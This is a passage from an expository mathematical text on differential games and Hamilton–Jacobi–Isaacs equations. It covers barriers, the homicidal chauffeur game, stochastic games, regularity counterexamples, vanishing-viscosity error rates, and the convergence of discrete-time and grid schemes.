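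Bettiol and colleagues recover a value by adding a condition on optimal play. At every point of the wall and for every gradient p, the one-move game must have a pair of optimal actions that moves the state strictly inwards. Together with Isaacs' condition and the two turning-back conditions, this gives V⁻ = V⁺. If the region is bounded, the common value is the unique continuous viscosity solution, with both tests holding up to the wall. The example violates the added condition because at p = 0 the optimal actions, a = 1 and b = 2, push the state outwards at speed 3.

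These hypotheses are demanding, since each player must be able to overpower the other at the wall. The paper argues that this matters little for engineering. If player a is a controller and player b a disturbance, the relevant value is the lower one, which requires only that the controller can overpower the disturbance.

One can also remove the wall by penalizing violations of the constraint. *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations for Two Classes of State-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (2021) adds a variable z, which acts as a limit on the cost. Roughly, the new payoff is the larger of the worst constraint violation along the path and the cost minus z. If player a can keep this payoff at or below 0, he can satisfy the constraint at a cost of at most z. The new value is the unique viscosity solution of a modified equation on the whole space, with z as an extra dimension.

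### Barriers

In pursuit games, the value can jump inside the region of play. *Anytime computation algorithms for approach-evasion differential games* (2013) gives a simple example. An evader and a pursuer move along opposite sides of a straight fence that runs from 0 to 10, each with a top speed of 1. The evader escapes by passing either end, unless the pursuer is within distance 1. The payoff is the time until escape, so the evader is player a.

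Suppose the evader is at 3. If the pursuer is at 4.01, the evader runs left, the gap never shrinks, and the evader escapes after 3 time units. If the pursuer is at 3.99, he can copy the evader's every move and block him forever. The escape time jumps from 3 to infinity when the gap falls to 1.

The line where the gap equals 1 is semipermeable: each player can prevent the other from pushing the state across it in one direction. For a surface with normal ν, this means that

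min over a of max over b of ν·f = max over b of min over a of ν·f = 0.

A barrier is a surface of this kind, usually made of several smooth pieces. In a pursuit game, Bernhard calls a state capturable if the pursuer can force capture in finite time, and safe if the evader can guarantee escape. Isaacs used the term "game of kind" for the problem of telling these states apart, and "game of degree" for the problem of finding the best capture time. Under Isaacs' condition, theorems of the alternative show that in broad classes of games every state is either capturable or safe, and a barrier separates the two.

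### The homicidal chauffeur

In the parking-lot chase, take the car's smallest turning radius as the unit of length and its speed as 1. The pedestrian has top speed μ < 1, and the car catches him at distance l. As in *Symbolic Optimal Control* (2017), put the car at the origin with the y-axis pointing forwards. The pedestrian's relative position then follows

x' = −ya + b₁, y' = xa − 1 + b₂,

where a in [−1, 1] is the steering, with a = 1 a hard right turn, and b is the pedestrian's velocity, with |b| ≤ μ.

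When the pedestrian is on the capture circle at an angle θ from straight ahead, turning the car does not change the distance at that instant, so the terms with a cancel. If he runs directly away, the distance changes at the rate μ − cos θ. The car can therefore force capture only on the arc where cos θ > μ, which Isaacs called the usable part of the circle. For μ = 0.5, this arc covers the 60 degrees on either side of straight ahead.

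The barriers start at the two ends of the usable part. They consist of paths on which the pedestrian only grazes the circle, with both sides playing as well as they can. We can find the right-hand one by integrating backwards from the grazing point, with the car turning hard right. If σ is the time left before grazing and cos θ₀ = μ, then

x = (l − μσ) sin(θ₀ + σ) + 1 − cos σ,

y = (l − μσ) cos(θ₀ + σ) + sin σ.

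This curve comes closest to the car's axis at σ = arcsin μ, where y = μ and

x = l + 1 − √(1 − μ²) − μ arcsin μ.

If this number is negative, the barrier crosses its mirror image on the left, closing off a region in front of the car. A pedestrian who starts outside that region can escape forever. If the number is positive, there is a gap between the barriers, and the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position by driving away, turning round and coming back. For μ = 0.5, the critical capture distance is about 0.128 turning radii.

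The value jumps in the second case too. Let μ = 0.5 and l = 0.3. The closest point of the right-hand barrier is about 0.17 to the right of the axis and 0.5 ahead. A pedestrian who starts just to the left of this point is caught after about 0.52 time units. One who starts just to the right of it slips past, and capture takes a whole manoeuvre longer because the car has to come round for another pass. The continuity argument for targets fails because the car cannot force the pedestrian into the capture circle from every point on its edge. If he is beside the car, being close to the circle does not help the car catch him.

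*Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025) shows that the barrier depends on the pedestrian's top speed and stays the same if he is also allowed to run more slowly. The barriers for two different top speeds never meet.

In most games, a single curve or surface traced back from the target forms only part of the barrier. Bernhard explains that one must join several pieces so that the corners, in John Breakwell's phrase, "do not leak". He adds that the value is usually discontinuous across further barriers inside the capture zone, and that these can affect the zone's extent.

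### Viscosity solutions that jump

We test a function u with jumps by using its semicontinuous envelopes. At each point, the upper envelope u* is the largest limit of u along sequences converging to that point, and the lower envelope u₍*₎ is the smallest. A bounded function u is a discontinuous viscosity solution if u* is a viscosity subsolution and u₍*₎ is a viscosity supersolution.

If ν points towards the higher side of a jump, we can add kν, for any k > 0, to the gradient of a test function that touches u* from above or u₍*₎ from below. For large k, the term −kH₀(x,ν) dominates the left side of u − 1 − H₀(x,Du) = 0. The subsolution test then requires H₀(x,ν) ≥ 0, and the supersolution test H₀(x,ν) ≤ 0. So H₀(x,ν) = 0, which under Isaacs' condition means that the value can jump only across a semipermeable surface.

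In the fence game, let y be the evader's position and z the pursuer's. The equation for the transformed escape time is

u − 1 + |u_y| − |u_z| = 0.

Away from the ends of the fence, u = 1 − exp(−y) where the gap z − y is greater than 1, and u = 1 where it is smaller. At the jump, a test function from above has gradient (k, −k) with k ≥ 0, so the left side of the equation is 0 + k − k = 0. A test function from below has gradient (exp(−y) + k, −k), and the left side is also 0. Both tests hold for every k ≥ 0 because the players are equally fast.

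These tests do not always select one function. Suppose the test game again has a fixed end time, with a terminal payoff of 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. One discontinuous solution is 0 where |x| ≤ τ and 1 elsewhere, and another is the constant 1. Both also match the terminal payoff in the sense of envelopes, yet they differ wherever |x| ≤ τ. The first corresponds to crediting player a for finishing as close to 0 as he likes, and the second to treating an exact hit as impossible.

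Barles describes how Emmanuel Barron and Robert Jensen used convexity to extend the uniqueness theory for a single controller to lower semicontinuous data. Their method uses only test functions from below but requires equality instead of an inequality. It does not work for games in general. For example, on the valley of the planar game with payoff −x² + y², the true value satisfies only an inequality when tested from below.

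Buckdahn and colleagues instead characterise the value as the smallest lower semicontinuous supersolution. In their games each player has a separate state and a separate wall, and can steer inwards from every point of that wall. The terminal payoff is bounded and lower semicontinuous, the sets of available velocities are convex, and the running cost either does not depend on the controls or satisfies a structural condition. They define the upper value with a small tolerance in the terminal payoff and let the tolerance tend to 0, so the minimiser only has to come close to a favourable state. With this definition the game has a value, and the characterisation holds. In the example with terminal payoff 0 at a single point, the value is the first of the two solutions.

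For games, the value is not always the only discontinuous viscosity solution, and the theorem does not establish uniqueness among such solutions. If the terminal payoff is locally Lipschitz, however, the value is too, and Buckdahn and colleagues show that it is the unique continuous viscosity solution.

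## Does random noise make the value smooth?

Random noise affects most real systems. If it acts in every direction and the players cannot influence it, averaging over it removes the kinks from the value, which then solves the Isaacs equation in the classical sense. Kinks can remain if the noise misses some directions, and the value may lack continuous second derivatives if the players control the noise.

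### What noise adds to the equation

Let the state follow

dx = f(s,x,a,b) ds + σ(s,x,a,b) dB.

Here B is a Brownian motion, so its change over a time h is independent of the past, with mean 0 and variance h in each coordinate. The matrix σ sets the strength and direction of the noise. The payoff is now the expected total cost.

Over a short time h the shocks move the state by an amount of order √h, which is much more than the distance fh due to the velocity. Their first-order effect on V averages to zero, but their second-order effect does not. It changes V on average by ½ tr(σσᵀD²V)h, where D²V is the matrix of second derivatives in the state and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is of the same order as the running cost, so the lower Hamiltonian becomes

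H⁻(t,x,p,X) = max over b of min over a of { L + p·f + ½ tr(σσᵀX) },

and the equation is −V_t − H⁻(t,x,DV,D²V) = 0. The upper Hamiltonian reverses the order of max and min, and Isaacs' condition must now hold for every symmetric matrix X as well.

Noise raises the value where V curves upwards and lowers it where V curves downwards. A minimiser who can influence the shocks therefore wants strong ones near a ridge and weak ones near a valley. If we add shocks √(2ε) dB to the test game x' = 2a + b, its equation becomes

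−V_t + |V_x| − εV_xx = 0.

The definition of a viscosity solution hardly changes. Test functions now need continuous second derivatives, and D²φ replaces D²V. This works because H never decreases when X increases, and a function that touches V from above at a point curves upwards at least as much as V there.

### The values are still the unique solutions

Buckdahn and Li write in *Stochastic Differential Games and Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs Equations* that Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis were the first to treat these games rigorously, in 1989. Fleming and Souganidis proved that V⁻ and V⁺ satisfy the dynamic programming principle and that each is the unique viscosity solution of its equation. Under Isaacs' condition the two values are equal.

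Buckdahn and Li simplified the proof by letting the players' controls depend on shocks from before the game began. The payoff is then a random variable even at the start, but the values are still deterministic. They do not change when a suitable drift is added to the Brownian path, and a random variable unaffected by all such drifts must be constant. The paper also covers payoffs whose running cost depends on the expected cost still to come.

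Nisio (1988), in *Stochastic Differential Games and Viscosity Solutions of Isaacs Equations*, had obtained part of this result by letting the players act in small time steps. Under Isaacs' condition, the limiting values V⁻ and V⁺ are both viscosity solutions. If the discount rate is also positive, the costs vanish at infinity and the data are smooth enough, V⁻ is the smallest supersolution and V⁺ the largest subsolution among continuous functions that vanish at infinity. Every other such solution therefore lies between them. Proving that V⁻ = V⁺ still requires a comparison principle.

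### Why comparison needs a new tool

The first-order proof looks for a maximum of

u(x) − v(y) − |x − y|²/(2δ),

where u is a subsolution and v a supersolution. (We can leave out time and the other penalty terms here.) The penalty provides a test function for each of them, and both have the same gradient p = (x − y)/δ. But their second derivatives differ: the one for u has the matrix I/δ and the one for v has −I/δ, where I is the identity matrix. When we subtract the two inequalities, the noise terms leave a quantity of order |σ|²/δ, which grows without limit as δ → 0. The contradiction disappears.

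Suppose for a moment that u and v are smooth, with second-derivative matrices X at x and Y at y. The expression has a maximum in x and y jointly, so for all vectors ξ and η,

ξ·Xξ − η·Yη ≤ |ξ − η|²/δ.

Taking ξ = η shows that X ≤ Y. If we instead take matching columns of σ(x) and σ(y), for the same actions, and add up the results, we get

tr(σσᵀ(x)X) − tr(σσᵀ(y)Y) ≤ |σ(x) − σ(y)|²/δ ≤ C²|x − y|²/δ.

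The right side tends to zero, as in the first-order proof, which again gives a contradiction. The earlier attempt failed because it varied x and y separately and so lost the information from maximizing over both together.

In 1988, Robert Jensen found a way to recover this information for functions without second derivatives. Hitoshi Ishii developed it further in 1989, and the result is now usually called Ishii's lemma. The lemma gives matrices X and Y that satisfy the joint inequality, typically with 3/δ in place of 1/δ, and that we can use in the two viscosity inequalities. The *User's Guide* by Crandall and colleagues presents the theory that grew out of this work.

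The proof first replaces u by its sup-convolution,

sup over y of { u(y) − |x − y|²/(2κ) }.

Adding |x|²/(2κ) to this function makes it convex, and by a theorem of Aleksandrov from 1939, a convex function has a second-order expansion at almost every point. The maximum might be one of the exceptions, but Jensen showed that adding an arbitrarily small linear term can move it to a nearby point where the expansion exists. The second-derivative matrices at these points stay bounded, so they have a limit as the linear term and then κ go to zero.

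### Noise that misses the kink

Since this theory allows σ to vanish, it includes games without noise and games with noise in only some directions. Take the planar game with payoff −x² + y² and add noise to the vertical motion only. The coordinates still separate, and the value is

V = −(|x| + τ)² + W(t,y),

where W solves the noisy equation in y. The valley along y = 0 disappears, but the ridge along x = 0 remains exactly as it was.

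The value can be smooth even in a direction where noise does not act directly, because noise can reach that direction indirectly. For example, a random force on a vehicle acts directly only on its velocity, but through the velocity it soon makes the position random too.

The players may also switch the noise off. Suppose dx = a dB on the line, with a in [0, 1] and no player b. With terminal payoff |x|, noise can only raise the expected payoff, so player a always chooses a = 0, and the value stays |x|, with its kink, at all times. With terminal payoff −|x|, player a chooses a = 1, and the value has no kink before the terminal time.

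### Fixed noise in every direction

Now suppose that σ does not depend on the controls and that σσᵀ is at least some fixed positive multiple of the identity. The players then affect only the terms without second derivatives:

−V_t − ½ tr(σσᵀD²V) = H(t,x,DV).

The left side is a heat equation running backwards from time T. If σ = √(2ε)I, V(t,x) is the average of g over a Gaussian distribution with mean x and variance 2ετ, plus an integral over later times s of similar averages of H(s,·,DV).

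V is Lipschitz, so H(s,·,DV) is bounded, and the averaging in this formula then gives V a Hölder continuous gradient. (A function is Hölder continuous if it changes by at most a constant times some positive power of the distance.) This makes H(s,·,DV) Hölder continuous in the state, and averaging again gives V continuous second derivatives, so V is a classical solution before time T. The argument does not require H to be convex or concave.

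In the test game with terminal payoff −x², the first two x-derivatives of V are now continuous, but the third still jumps at x = 0, where the ridge was. V is even in x and falls as |x| grows, so for x > 0 the equation is −V_t − V_x − εV_xx = 0. Differentiating it in x and letting x → 0 gives V_xxx = −V_xx/ε just to the right of 0, and by symmetry V_xxx = V_xx/ε just to the left. Player a also no longer needs to choose a side at 0, because a random shock immediately moves the state off it.

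### When the players control strong noise

The hardest case is noise that always acts in every direction but whose strength depends on the controls. Most of the theory concerns equations without time or gradient terms,

F(D²u) = 0, where λ tr N ≤ F(M + N) − F(M) ≤ Λ tr N

for all symmetric M, all positive semidefinite N and some fixed 0 < λ ≤ Λ. Such an F is called uniformly elliptic. In a game it is a min-max of expressions that are linear in D²u, and the condition means that the variance of the shocks has fixed positive bounds in every direction.

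Strong noise removes the kinks here. Every continuous viscosity solution has a Hölder continuous gradient, as Chu (2026) recalls in *Nirenberg's Theorem and Singular Solutions from Traceless Symmetric Matrices*. Whether it also has continuous second derivatives depends on F and the dimension.

With only one player, F is a minimum or a maximum of linear functions, so it is concave or convex. The Evans–Krylov theorem, which Lawrence Evans and Nicolai Krylov proved independently in the early 1980s, then gives Hölder continuous second derivatives in any dimension, but the Hölder exponent can be arbitrarily small. For every s between 0 and 1, *Bellman Equations with Sub-Lipschitz Hessians* (2026) constructs a four-dimensional problem in which a single player chooses between two noise matrices and the second derivatives have exponent exactly s at the origin.

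With two players, F is usually neither convex nor concave. In dimension two, solutions still have continuous second derivatives, by a theorem of Louis Nirenberg from the 1950s. The first counterexample in higher dimensions came from Nadirashvili and Vlăduț (2009), in *Nonclassical Solutions of Fully Nonlinear Elliptic Equations*, and used quaternions to build a solution in dimension 12. With Vladimir Tkachev, they later brought the dimension down to five. Chu (2026), in *On Singular Sets of Fully Nonlinear Uniformly Elliptic Equations*, gives the formula for this solution as w = P(x)/|x|, with w(0) = 0 and

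P = x₁³ + (3x₁/2)(z₁² + z₂² − 2z₃² − 2x₂²) + (3√3/2)(x₂z₁² − x₂z₂² + 2z₁z₂z₃).

Along the first coordinate axis, w = x₁|x₁|, so its second derivative jumps from −2 to 2 at the origin. Multiplying x by any t > 0 multiplies w by t², so the second derivatives depend only on the direction of x. They could have a limit at the origin only if w were a quadratic polynomial.

Chu also writes down an explicit F, and from it we can read off a game. Player a names a matrix M from the set of all second-derivative matrices of w away from the origin, and player b names a unit vector e. The state has no drift. Its shocks have covariance σσᵀ = 2Q, with Q = I + 44√5 eeᵀ, and the running cost is −tr(QM). The equation for the upper value is

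−V_t − min over M of max over e of tr(Q(D²V − M)) = 0.

If V = w, player a can make the trace zero by choosing M = D²w(x). He cannot do better, because for any two matrices in the set, the largest eigenvalue of their difference is at least 1/44 of the difference's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). So with terminal payoff w, the function V(t,x) = w(x) solves the equation at all times. The noise never smooths V, even though the noise acts in every direction with at least a fixed strength.

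Adding coordinates that play no role gives counterexamples in every dimension above five. Dimensions three and four were still open in November 2026, according to Chu's *Singular solutions from simple Euclidean Jordan algebras* (2026). *Homogeneous Solutions of Fully Nonlinear Elliptic Equations in Four Dimensions* (2012), also by Nadirashvili and Vlăduț, shows that a counterexample in dimension four cannot scale the way w does.

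Smoothness can fail at many points. Chu added infinitely many small copies of w to P and obtained a solution in five dimensions for which the points with no neighbourhood where the second derivatives are continuous form a set of positive volume. This cannot happen if F has uniformly continuous first derivatives, but the F of a game generally has kinks where a player switches actions. The second derivatives can exist at a point without being continuous around it, and the set where they don't exist always has a dimension strictly lower than that of the space.

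Some games have smoother solutions. Chu proved that if the region, the boundary data and F are all symmetric under rotations about an axis, the solution has Hölder continuous second derivatives in any dimension, because it depends on only two variables. Gutiérrez and Huang (2026), who study equations whose F is not differentiable, proved that solutions to several classes of Isaacs equations are smooth outside a closed set of volume zero. In one class, each player contributes a separate term to the covariance and the cost, and the maximum over one player's actions is, roughly, a smooth function of D²u. They note that no such partial result existed for Isaacs equations before.

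### Noise of nearly equal strength

The game for w has 1 + 44√5 ≈ 99 times as much variance in the direction e as in the other directions. If Λ/λ is close enough to 1, all solutions have Hölder continuous second derivatives, so a solution like w can't occur.

The Cordes condition is a more explicit restriction of this kind. It requires every available covariance matrix A = σσᵀ in dimension n to satisfy

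|A|²/(tr A)² ≤ 1/(n − 1 + δ) for some fixed δ in (0, 1],

where |A|² is the sum of the squared entries. In dimension two, this follows from uniform ellipticity. In dimension five, if the noise is stronger in one direction and equal in the other four, the ratio of the variances must stay below 8/3.

Sprekeler and Tran (2026), in *Analytical and Numerical Periodic Homogenization of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman and Isaacs Equations*, recall that under this condition the Isaacs equation on a bounded convex region, with zero boundary data, has a unique strong solution. This solution satisfies the equation almost everywhere, and its second derivatives exist almost everywhere and are square-integrable but need not be continuous.

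The proof multiplies each linear expression in the min-max by the positive number tr A/|A|². This does not change where the min-max is zero, but it brings every covariance matrix within √(1 − δ) of the identity. The equation is then a small perturbation of the equation for the Laplacian, and a fixed-point argument solves it. The proof does not need convexity, because a min-max of small perturbations is still small.

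### Letting the noise vanish

Fixed noise makes the value smooth, but it also changes the game. To see by how much, add shocks √(2ε) dB in each coordinate to a game without noise. The new value Vᵉ satisfies

−V_t − H(t,x,DV) − εΔV = 0,

and by the stability argument any uniform limit as ε → 0 is a viscosity solution of the original equation. The size of the error depends on the kinks and on how long the state stays near them.

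If H = 0 and the terminal payoff is |x| on the line, then V = |x|, and Vᵉ is the average of |x + √(2ετ)Z|, where Z is a standard normal variable. At x = 0 the error is

Vᵉ − V = 2√(ετ/π),

which is about 0.113 for ε = 0.01 and τ = 1. To halve it, we have to divide ε by four.

No game with Lipschitz data has a worse order of error than this. A short proof comes from Cecchin and Goffi (2025), in *Convergence Rates for the Vanishing Viscosity Approximation*, who use sup-convolutions instead of doubling the variables. Suppose for simplicity that H depends only on p and that g, and therefore V, has Lipschitz constant K in the state. Let

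W(t,x) = sup over y of { V(t,y) − |x − y|²/(2κ) }.

Then V ≤ W ≤ V + K²κ/2, since the penalty outweighs any gain from a distant y. W is the highest of many shifted copies of V, each of which solves the original equation, so it is a subsolution. A test function that touches W from above cannot curve downwards more sharply than −1/κ in any direction. In n dimensions, the noise term −εΔφ is therefore at most nε/κ. It follows that

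W − nετ/κ − K²κ/2

is a subsolution of the noisy equation and lies below g at time T. By comparison it lies below Vᵉ, so

V − Vᵉ ≤ nετ/κ + K²κ/2.

The best choice, κ = √(2nετ)/K, gives the bound K√(2nετ). Using an infimum and a positive penalty gives the same bound for Vᵉ − V. In the example with payoff |x|, the bound is about 0.141, not far above the true error of 0.113. If H also depends on x and is Lipschitz in x, the proof has an additional error term of order κ, and the rate is still √ε.

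A kink does not always cause an error of this order. In the test game with payoff −x², optimal play pushes the state away from 0 at speed 1, with or without noise. With noise, the average of x² grows at the rate 2E|x| + 2ε, where E denotes the average. The average distance E|x| exceeds its value without noise by at most ε, because the outward motion soon carries the state away from 0. Integrating over the remaining time shows that

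2ετ ≤ V − Vᵉ ≤ 4ετ

everywhere. For ε = 0.01 and τ = 1, the error is between 0.02 and 0.04, even at the ridge. When H = 0, by contrast, nothing but the noise moves the state away from the kink.

An error of order ε is also guaranteed if ΔV stays between −C and C, since V + Cετ is then a supersolution of the noisy equation and V − Cετ a subsolution. For example, with payoff x² the test game has the value max(|x| − τ, 0)², whose second derivative lies between 0 and 2, so the error is at most 2ετ. Cecchin and Goffi list the main known cases for first-order equations:

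- The error is of order ε under certain geometric conditions, such as convexity of the data, or for a short enough time to go.
- If H is uniformly convex in p, the error is at most of order ε|log ε|, and this is sharp.
- If we measure the error by its integral over the state space instead of its maximum, order ε holds more widely, including for some H that are neither convex nor concave.
- An upper bound on ΔVᵉ whose integral over time is finite gives order ε, but only for the error in one direction.

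Their own theorem also covers games that already have noise, possibly missing in some directions, with an H that is neither convex nor concave in the first or second derivatives. The added term can be nonlinear and need not act in every direction. Suppose that V is Hölder continuous in the state with exponent α and g with exponent η ≤ α, and that

|H(t,x,p,X) − H(t,y,p,X)| ≤ C|x − y|^β (1 + |p|^γ).

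If r = β − γ(1 − α) is positive, the error is at most of order ε^m, where m is the smaller of η/2 and r/(r + 2 − α). For Lipschitz data (α = β = η = 1), the bound is again √ε, however fast H grows with p. If α = β = η = ½ and γ = 0, the bound weakens to ε^(1/4).

The assumption on H is restrictive for noisy games. X does not appear on the right side, so the bound must hold however large the second derivatives are. The theorem therefore applies to games in which the players control the noise, but generally not when the strength of the noise also depends on the state.

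## Do discrete-time games and grid schemes converge to the value?

To compute a value for which we have no formula, we replace continuous time by short steps and the state space by a grid. Suppose we know the value V_old at the end of a step of length h. One step of discrete dynamic programming gives the value at its beginning:

V_new(x) = max over b of min over a of { hL(x,a,b) + V_old(x + hf(x,a,b)) }.

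Starting from the terminal payoff g and repeating this T/h times gives Fleming's lower value for steps of length h. It is the value of a game in which player b announces an action at the start of each step, player a replies, and both hold their actions until the next step. Exchanging max and min gives the upper value, where player a announces first.

### Two steps by hand

Take the test game x' = 2a + b with terminal payoff −x². Player a wants to finish far from 0 and player b close to it. With one step to go, player b can reduce |x| by h, though not below 0, and player a then adds 2h. So

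V₁(x) = −(max(|x| − h, 0) + 2h)².

This equals the true value, −(|x| + h)², where |x| ≥ h. At x = 0 it is −4h² instead of the true −h², because player b has nothing to cancel when he announces his action and cannot react to player a's push before the step ends.

With two steps to go, the first step leaves the state at least 2h from 0, so in the second step player b can use his full strength:

V₂(x) = −(max(|x| − h, 0) + 3h)².

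Only the first step puts player b at a disadvantage, however many steps follow. With time τ to go, the lower value at x = 0 is −(τ + h)² instead of −τ². For τ = 1, this is −2.25 when h = 0.5, −1.21 when h = 0.1 and −1.0201 when h = 0.01.

If player a announces first, he adds 2h and player b always removes h. The upper value is then exactly −(|x| + τ)² for every h.

### Souganidis's theorem

Write S_h for the update that turns V_old into V_new. Souganidis proved convergence for every update with a few simple properties, whether or not it comes from a game. When H depends only on p, the main ones are:

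- **Order.** If u ≤ v everywhere, then S_h u ≤ S_h v everywhere.
- **Constants.** S_h(u + k) = S_h u + k for every constant k.
- **Stability.** S_h changes a Lipschitz function by at most a constant times h and does not increase its Lipschitz constant.
- **Consistency.** For smooth φ, (S_hφ − φ)/h tends to H(Dφ) as h → 0, uniformly over all φ with a common bound on their first and second derivatives.

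If the terminal payoff is bounded and uniformly continuous, the repeated updates then converge uniformly to the viscosity solution as the longest step tends to 0, even if the steps have different lengths. Souganidis gives a version for H that also depends on time, state and the value itself, in which the Lipschitz constant may grow at a bounded rate.

The first two properties ensure that an error made in one step, such as a rounding error, does not grow in later steps. If u and v differ by at most k, then u ≤ v + k, so S_h u ≤ S_h v + k. The same holds with u and v exchanged, so S_h u and S_h v also differ by at most k. Michael Crandall and Luc Tartar proved conversely that an update that commutes with constants and never enlarges the difference between two functions must preserve order.

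The game's update has these properties. Raising V_old raises the expression in braces for every pair of actions, and a constant passes straight through the max and min. For a smooth φ, Taylor's theorem gives

φ(x + hf) = φ(x) + hDφ·f + an error of at most ½h²C²|D²φ|,

where C bounds the speed. The error bound is the same for all actions, so the max-min changes by no more than this. Dividing by h leaves H⁻(x,Dφ) in the limit, or H⁺ if player a announces first.

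### The test function inside the update

Suppose that the approximations V_h converge locally uniformly to a function u, and let φ touch u from above at (t₀,x₀). As in the proof of stability, we may assume that they touch only there. Then V_h − φ has a local maximum at a nearby point (t_h,x_h). Call this maximum ξ_h. Near the point V_h ≤ φ + ξ_h, and the update at x_h uses only values within distance Ch. By the first two properties,

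V_h(t_h,x_h) = S_h[V_h(t_h + h,·)](x_h) ≤ S_h[φ(t_h + h,·)](x_h) + ξ_h.

The left side equals φ(t_h,x_h) + ξ_h, so ξ_h cancels. After we subtract φ(t_h + h,x_h) and divide by h, the left side tends to −φ_t and, by consistency, the right side tends to H(Dφ). This gives −φ_t − H(Dφ) ≤ 0, the subsolution inequality. Test functions from below give the supersolution inequality in the same way.

This argument assumes that V_h converges. For Lipschitz data, the stability bounds guarantee that every sequence of steps h tending to 0 has a subsequence along which V_h converges. Every such limit solves the same problem, which has only one solution, so the whole family converges. Souganidis avoided subsequences by doubling the variables with V_h in place of one of the two solutions, which also gives an error estimate.

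### Convergence without Lipschitz bounds

Barles and Souganidis (1991), in *Convergence of approximation schemes for fully nonlinear second order equations*, need only a bound on the size of V_h. They take the largest and smallest limits that the approximations can have near each point:

ū(t,x) = lim sup V_h(s,y) and u̲(t,x) = lim inf V_h(s,y), as h → 0 and (s,y) → (t,x).

These limits always exist, though they may be discontinuous. The argument with test functions shows that ū is a subsolution and u̲ a supersolution. The comparison principle for discontinuous subsolutions and supersolutions then gives ū ≤ u̲. Since u̲ ≤ ū by definition, the two are equal. Their common value is the continuous viscosity solution, and V_h converges to it locally uniformly.

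Comparison is thus the only part of the proof that concerns the limiting equation alone, and Barles and Souganidis call it "the only limiting step" of their method. It fails in the test game whose running cost is 0 at x = 0 and 1 elsewhere, with no terminal payoff. Both updates preserve order, are stable and are consistent with the same equation in the extended sense, but this equation has two solutions. The discrete values converge to min(|x|, τ) if player b announces first and to τ if player a does. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover pursuit games whose value jumps across a barrier.

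The 1991 theorem also covers implicit schemes, in which V_new appears on both sides, and equations with second derivatives. It still holds if the order property fails by an amount small compared with h. Boundary conditions need no separate treatment, because one can regard them as a discontinuity of the equation at the boundary.

One of the paper's examples is a game with noise and no drift or running cost. In each step the players choose actions, and independent coin tosses η, each ±1, then move the state by √h σ(a,b)η. The update is

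V_new(x) = max over b of min over a of E[V_old(x + √h σ(a,b)η)],

where E denotes the average. Like Brownian noise, the tosses contribute ½ tr(σσᵀD²φ) in the limit. The discrete values therefore converge to the lower value of the stochastic game, even if the noise vanishes in some directions. Earlier convergence results of this kind required the equation to be convex or concave, which excluded most games.

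### Fleming's and Friedman's games have the same limit

In each step of Friedman's lower game, the players choose whole controls instead of constant actions, and player a sees player b's control before choosing his own. As in Fleming's game, player a therefore knows what player b will do until the end of the step.

This foresight has no effect in the limit. During a step the state moves by at most Ch. Up to an error that vanishes with h, a smooth φ plus the running cost therefore changes at a rate that depends only on the current actions a(s) and b(s). Player b can hold the action that is best for him in the one-move game, and player a can do no better than to answer each b(s) separately. Both games thus give the same limit for (S_hφ − φ)/h, namely H⁻(x,Dφ), so by Souganidis's theorem their lower values converge to the same function. (To obtain a measurable answer, he approximates controls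 by functions with finitely many values.)

The common limit is V⁻, and the upper values converge to V⁺ in the same way. The dynamics must be continuous and Lipschitz in the state. The running cost and terminal payoff need only be continuous and may be unbounded, because the state stays in a bounded region from a given start.

Adding division points to Friedman's game shortens player a's foresight, so the lower value cannot decrease. In the test game, where only the average of each control over a step matters, Friedman's and Fleming's updates coincide. With payoff −x², the lower value at 0 is −(τ + h)², which rises to −τ² as h goes to 0.

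Souganidis also shows that one can split a Hamiltonian H₁ + H₂, solving with H₁ alone for a time h and then with H₂ alone for a time h. In the test game, only player a moves under H₁ = −2|p|, and only player b moves under H₂ = |p|. Solving with H₁ replaces the value at x by the lowest value within distance 2h of x, and solving with H₂ replaces it by the highest within distance h. Applying both steps gives Fleming's lower or upper update, depending on the order.

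### A plausible scheme that fails

So far x has been continuous. On a grid with spacing Δx, we store only the values V_j at the nodes x = jΔx. The test game's equation is V_τ = −|V_x| in terms of the time to go, which suggests replacing V_x by the slope between the two neighbours:

V_j,new = V_j − Δt|V_{j+1} − V_{j−1}|/(2Δx).

This reproduces the equation on smooth functions. But if it starts from −x² with a node at 0, the neighbours of that node always have equal values by symmetry, so the computed slope there is 0 and the value at the node stays 0. The true value is −τ², so the error at τ = 1 is 1 for every Δx and Δt.

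The scheme is not monotone, because raising V_{j+1} lowers the output when V_{j+1} is greater than V_{j−1}. The convergence proof therefore fails at the step that replaces V_h by φ + ξ_h inside the update.

The Lax–Friedrichs scheme repairs this by replacing V_j with the average of its neighbours:

V_j,new = ½(V_{j+1} + V_{j−1}) − Δt|V_{j+1} − V_{j−1}|/(2Δx).

Raising one neighbouring value by a small amount ε now raises the average by ε/2 and changes the second term by at most εΔt/(2Δx), so the scheme is monotone if Δt ≤ Δx. With Δt = Δx, the right side is the smaller of the two neighbouring values, and starting from −x² the scheme gives −(|x| + τ)² exactly at every node.

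Averaging works like added noise. It contributes about ½Δx²V_xx per step, which corresponds to a viscosity of Δx²/(2Δt). This viscosity has to vanish, so Δt must shrink more slowly than Δx².

Falcone and Ferretti (2016), in *Numerical methods for Hamilton–Jacobi type equations*, give the general condition Δt ≤ Δx/M, where M is the largest size of the derivative of H over the slopes that occur. Influence then travels at most one cell per step. They also describe upwind schemes, which take the difference on the side the influence comes from. Where that direction changes, an upwind scheme needs special care to stay monotone, and its time-step condition is twice as strict.

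Crandall and Lions (1984), in *Two approximations of solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, proved convergence with explicit error estimates for finite-difference schemes that are consistent, use V only through differences between nodes, and are monotone for slopes somewhat larger than those of the data. Their theorem does not require a convex Hamiltonian, so it applies to games.

### Following the dynamics on the grid

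Semi-Lagrangian schemes keep the max-min update but evaluate V_old at x + hf by interpolation, since this point usually lies between nodes. Linear interpolation averages nearby values with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It therefore preserves order and commutes with adding constants, so the scheme is monotone without a condition like Δt ≤ Δx.

Interpolation introduces an error in every step. In one dimension, for smooth φ, this error is at most half the bound on the second derivative times the product of the distances from x + hf to the two surrounding nodes. One of these nodes is within Ch of x + hf, because the step started at a node, and the other is within Δx. The error per step is therefore at most of order hΔx. After division by h, it tends to 0 as Δx does, whatever the ratio h/Δx.

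A parabola through three nodes would be more accurate for smooth functions, but it does not preserve order. Halfway between the first two nodes, the weights are 3/8, 3/4 and −1/8, so raising the third value by 8 lowers the interpolated value by 1.

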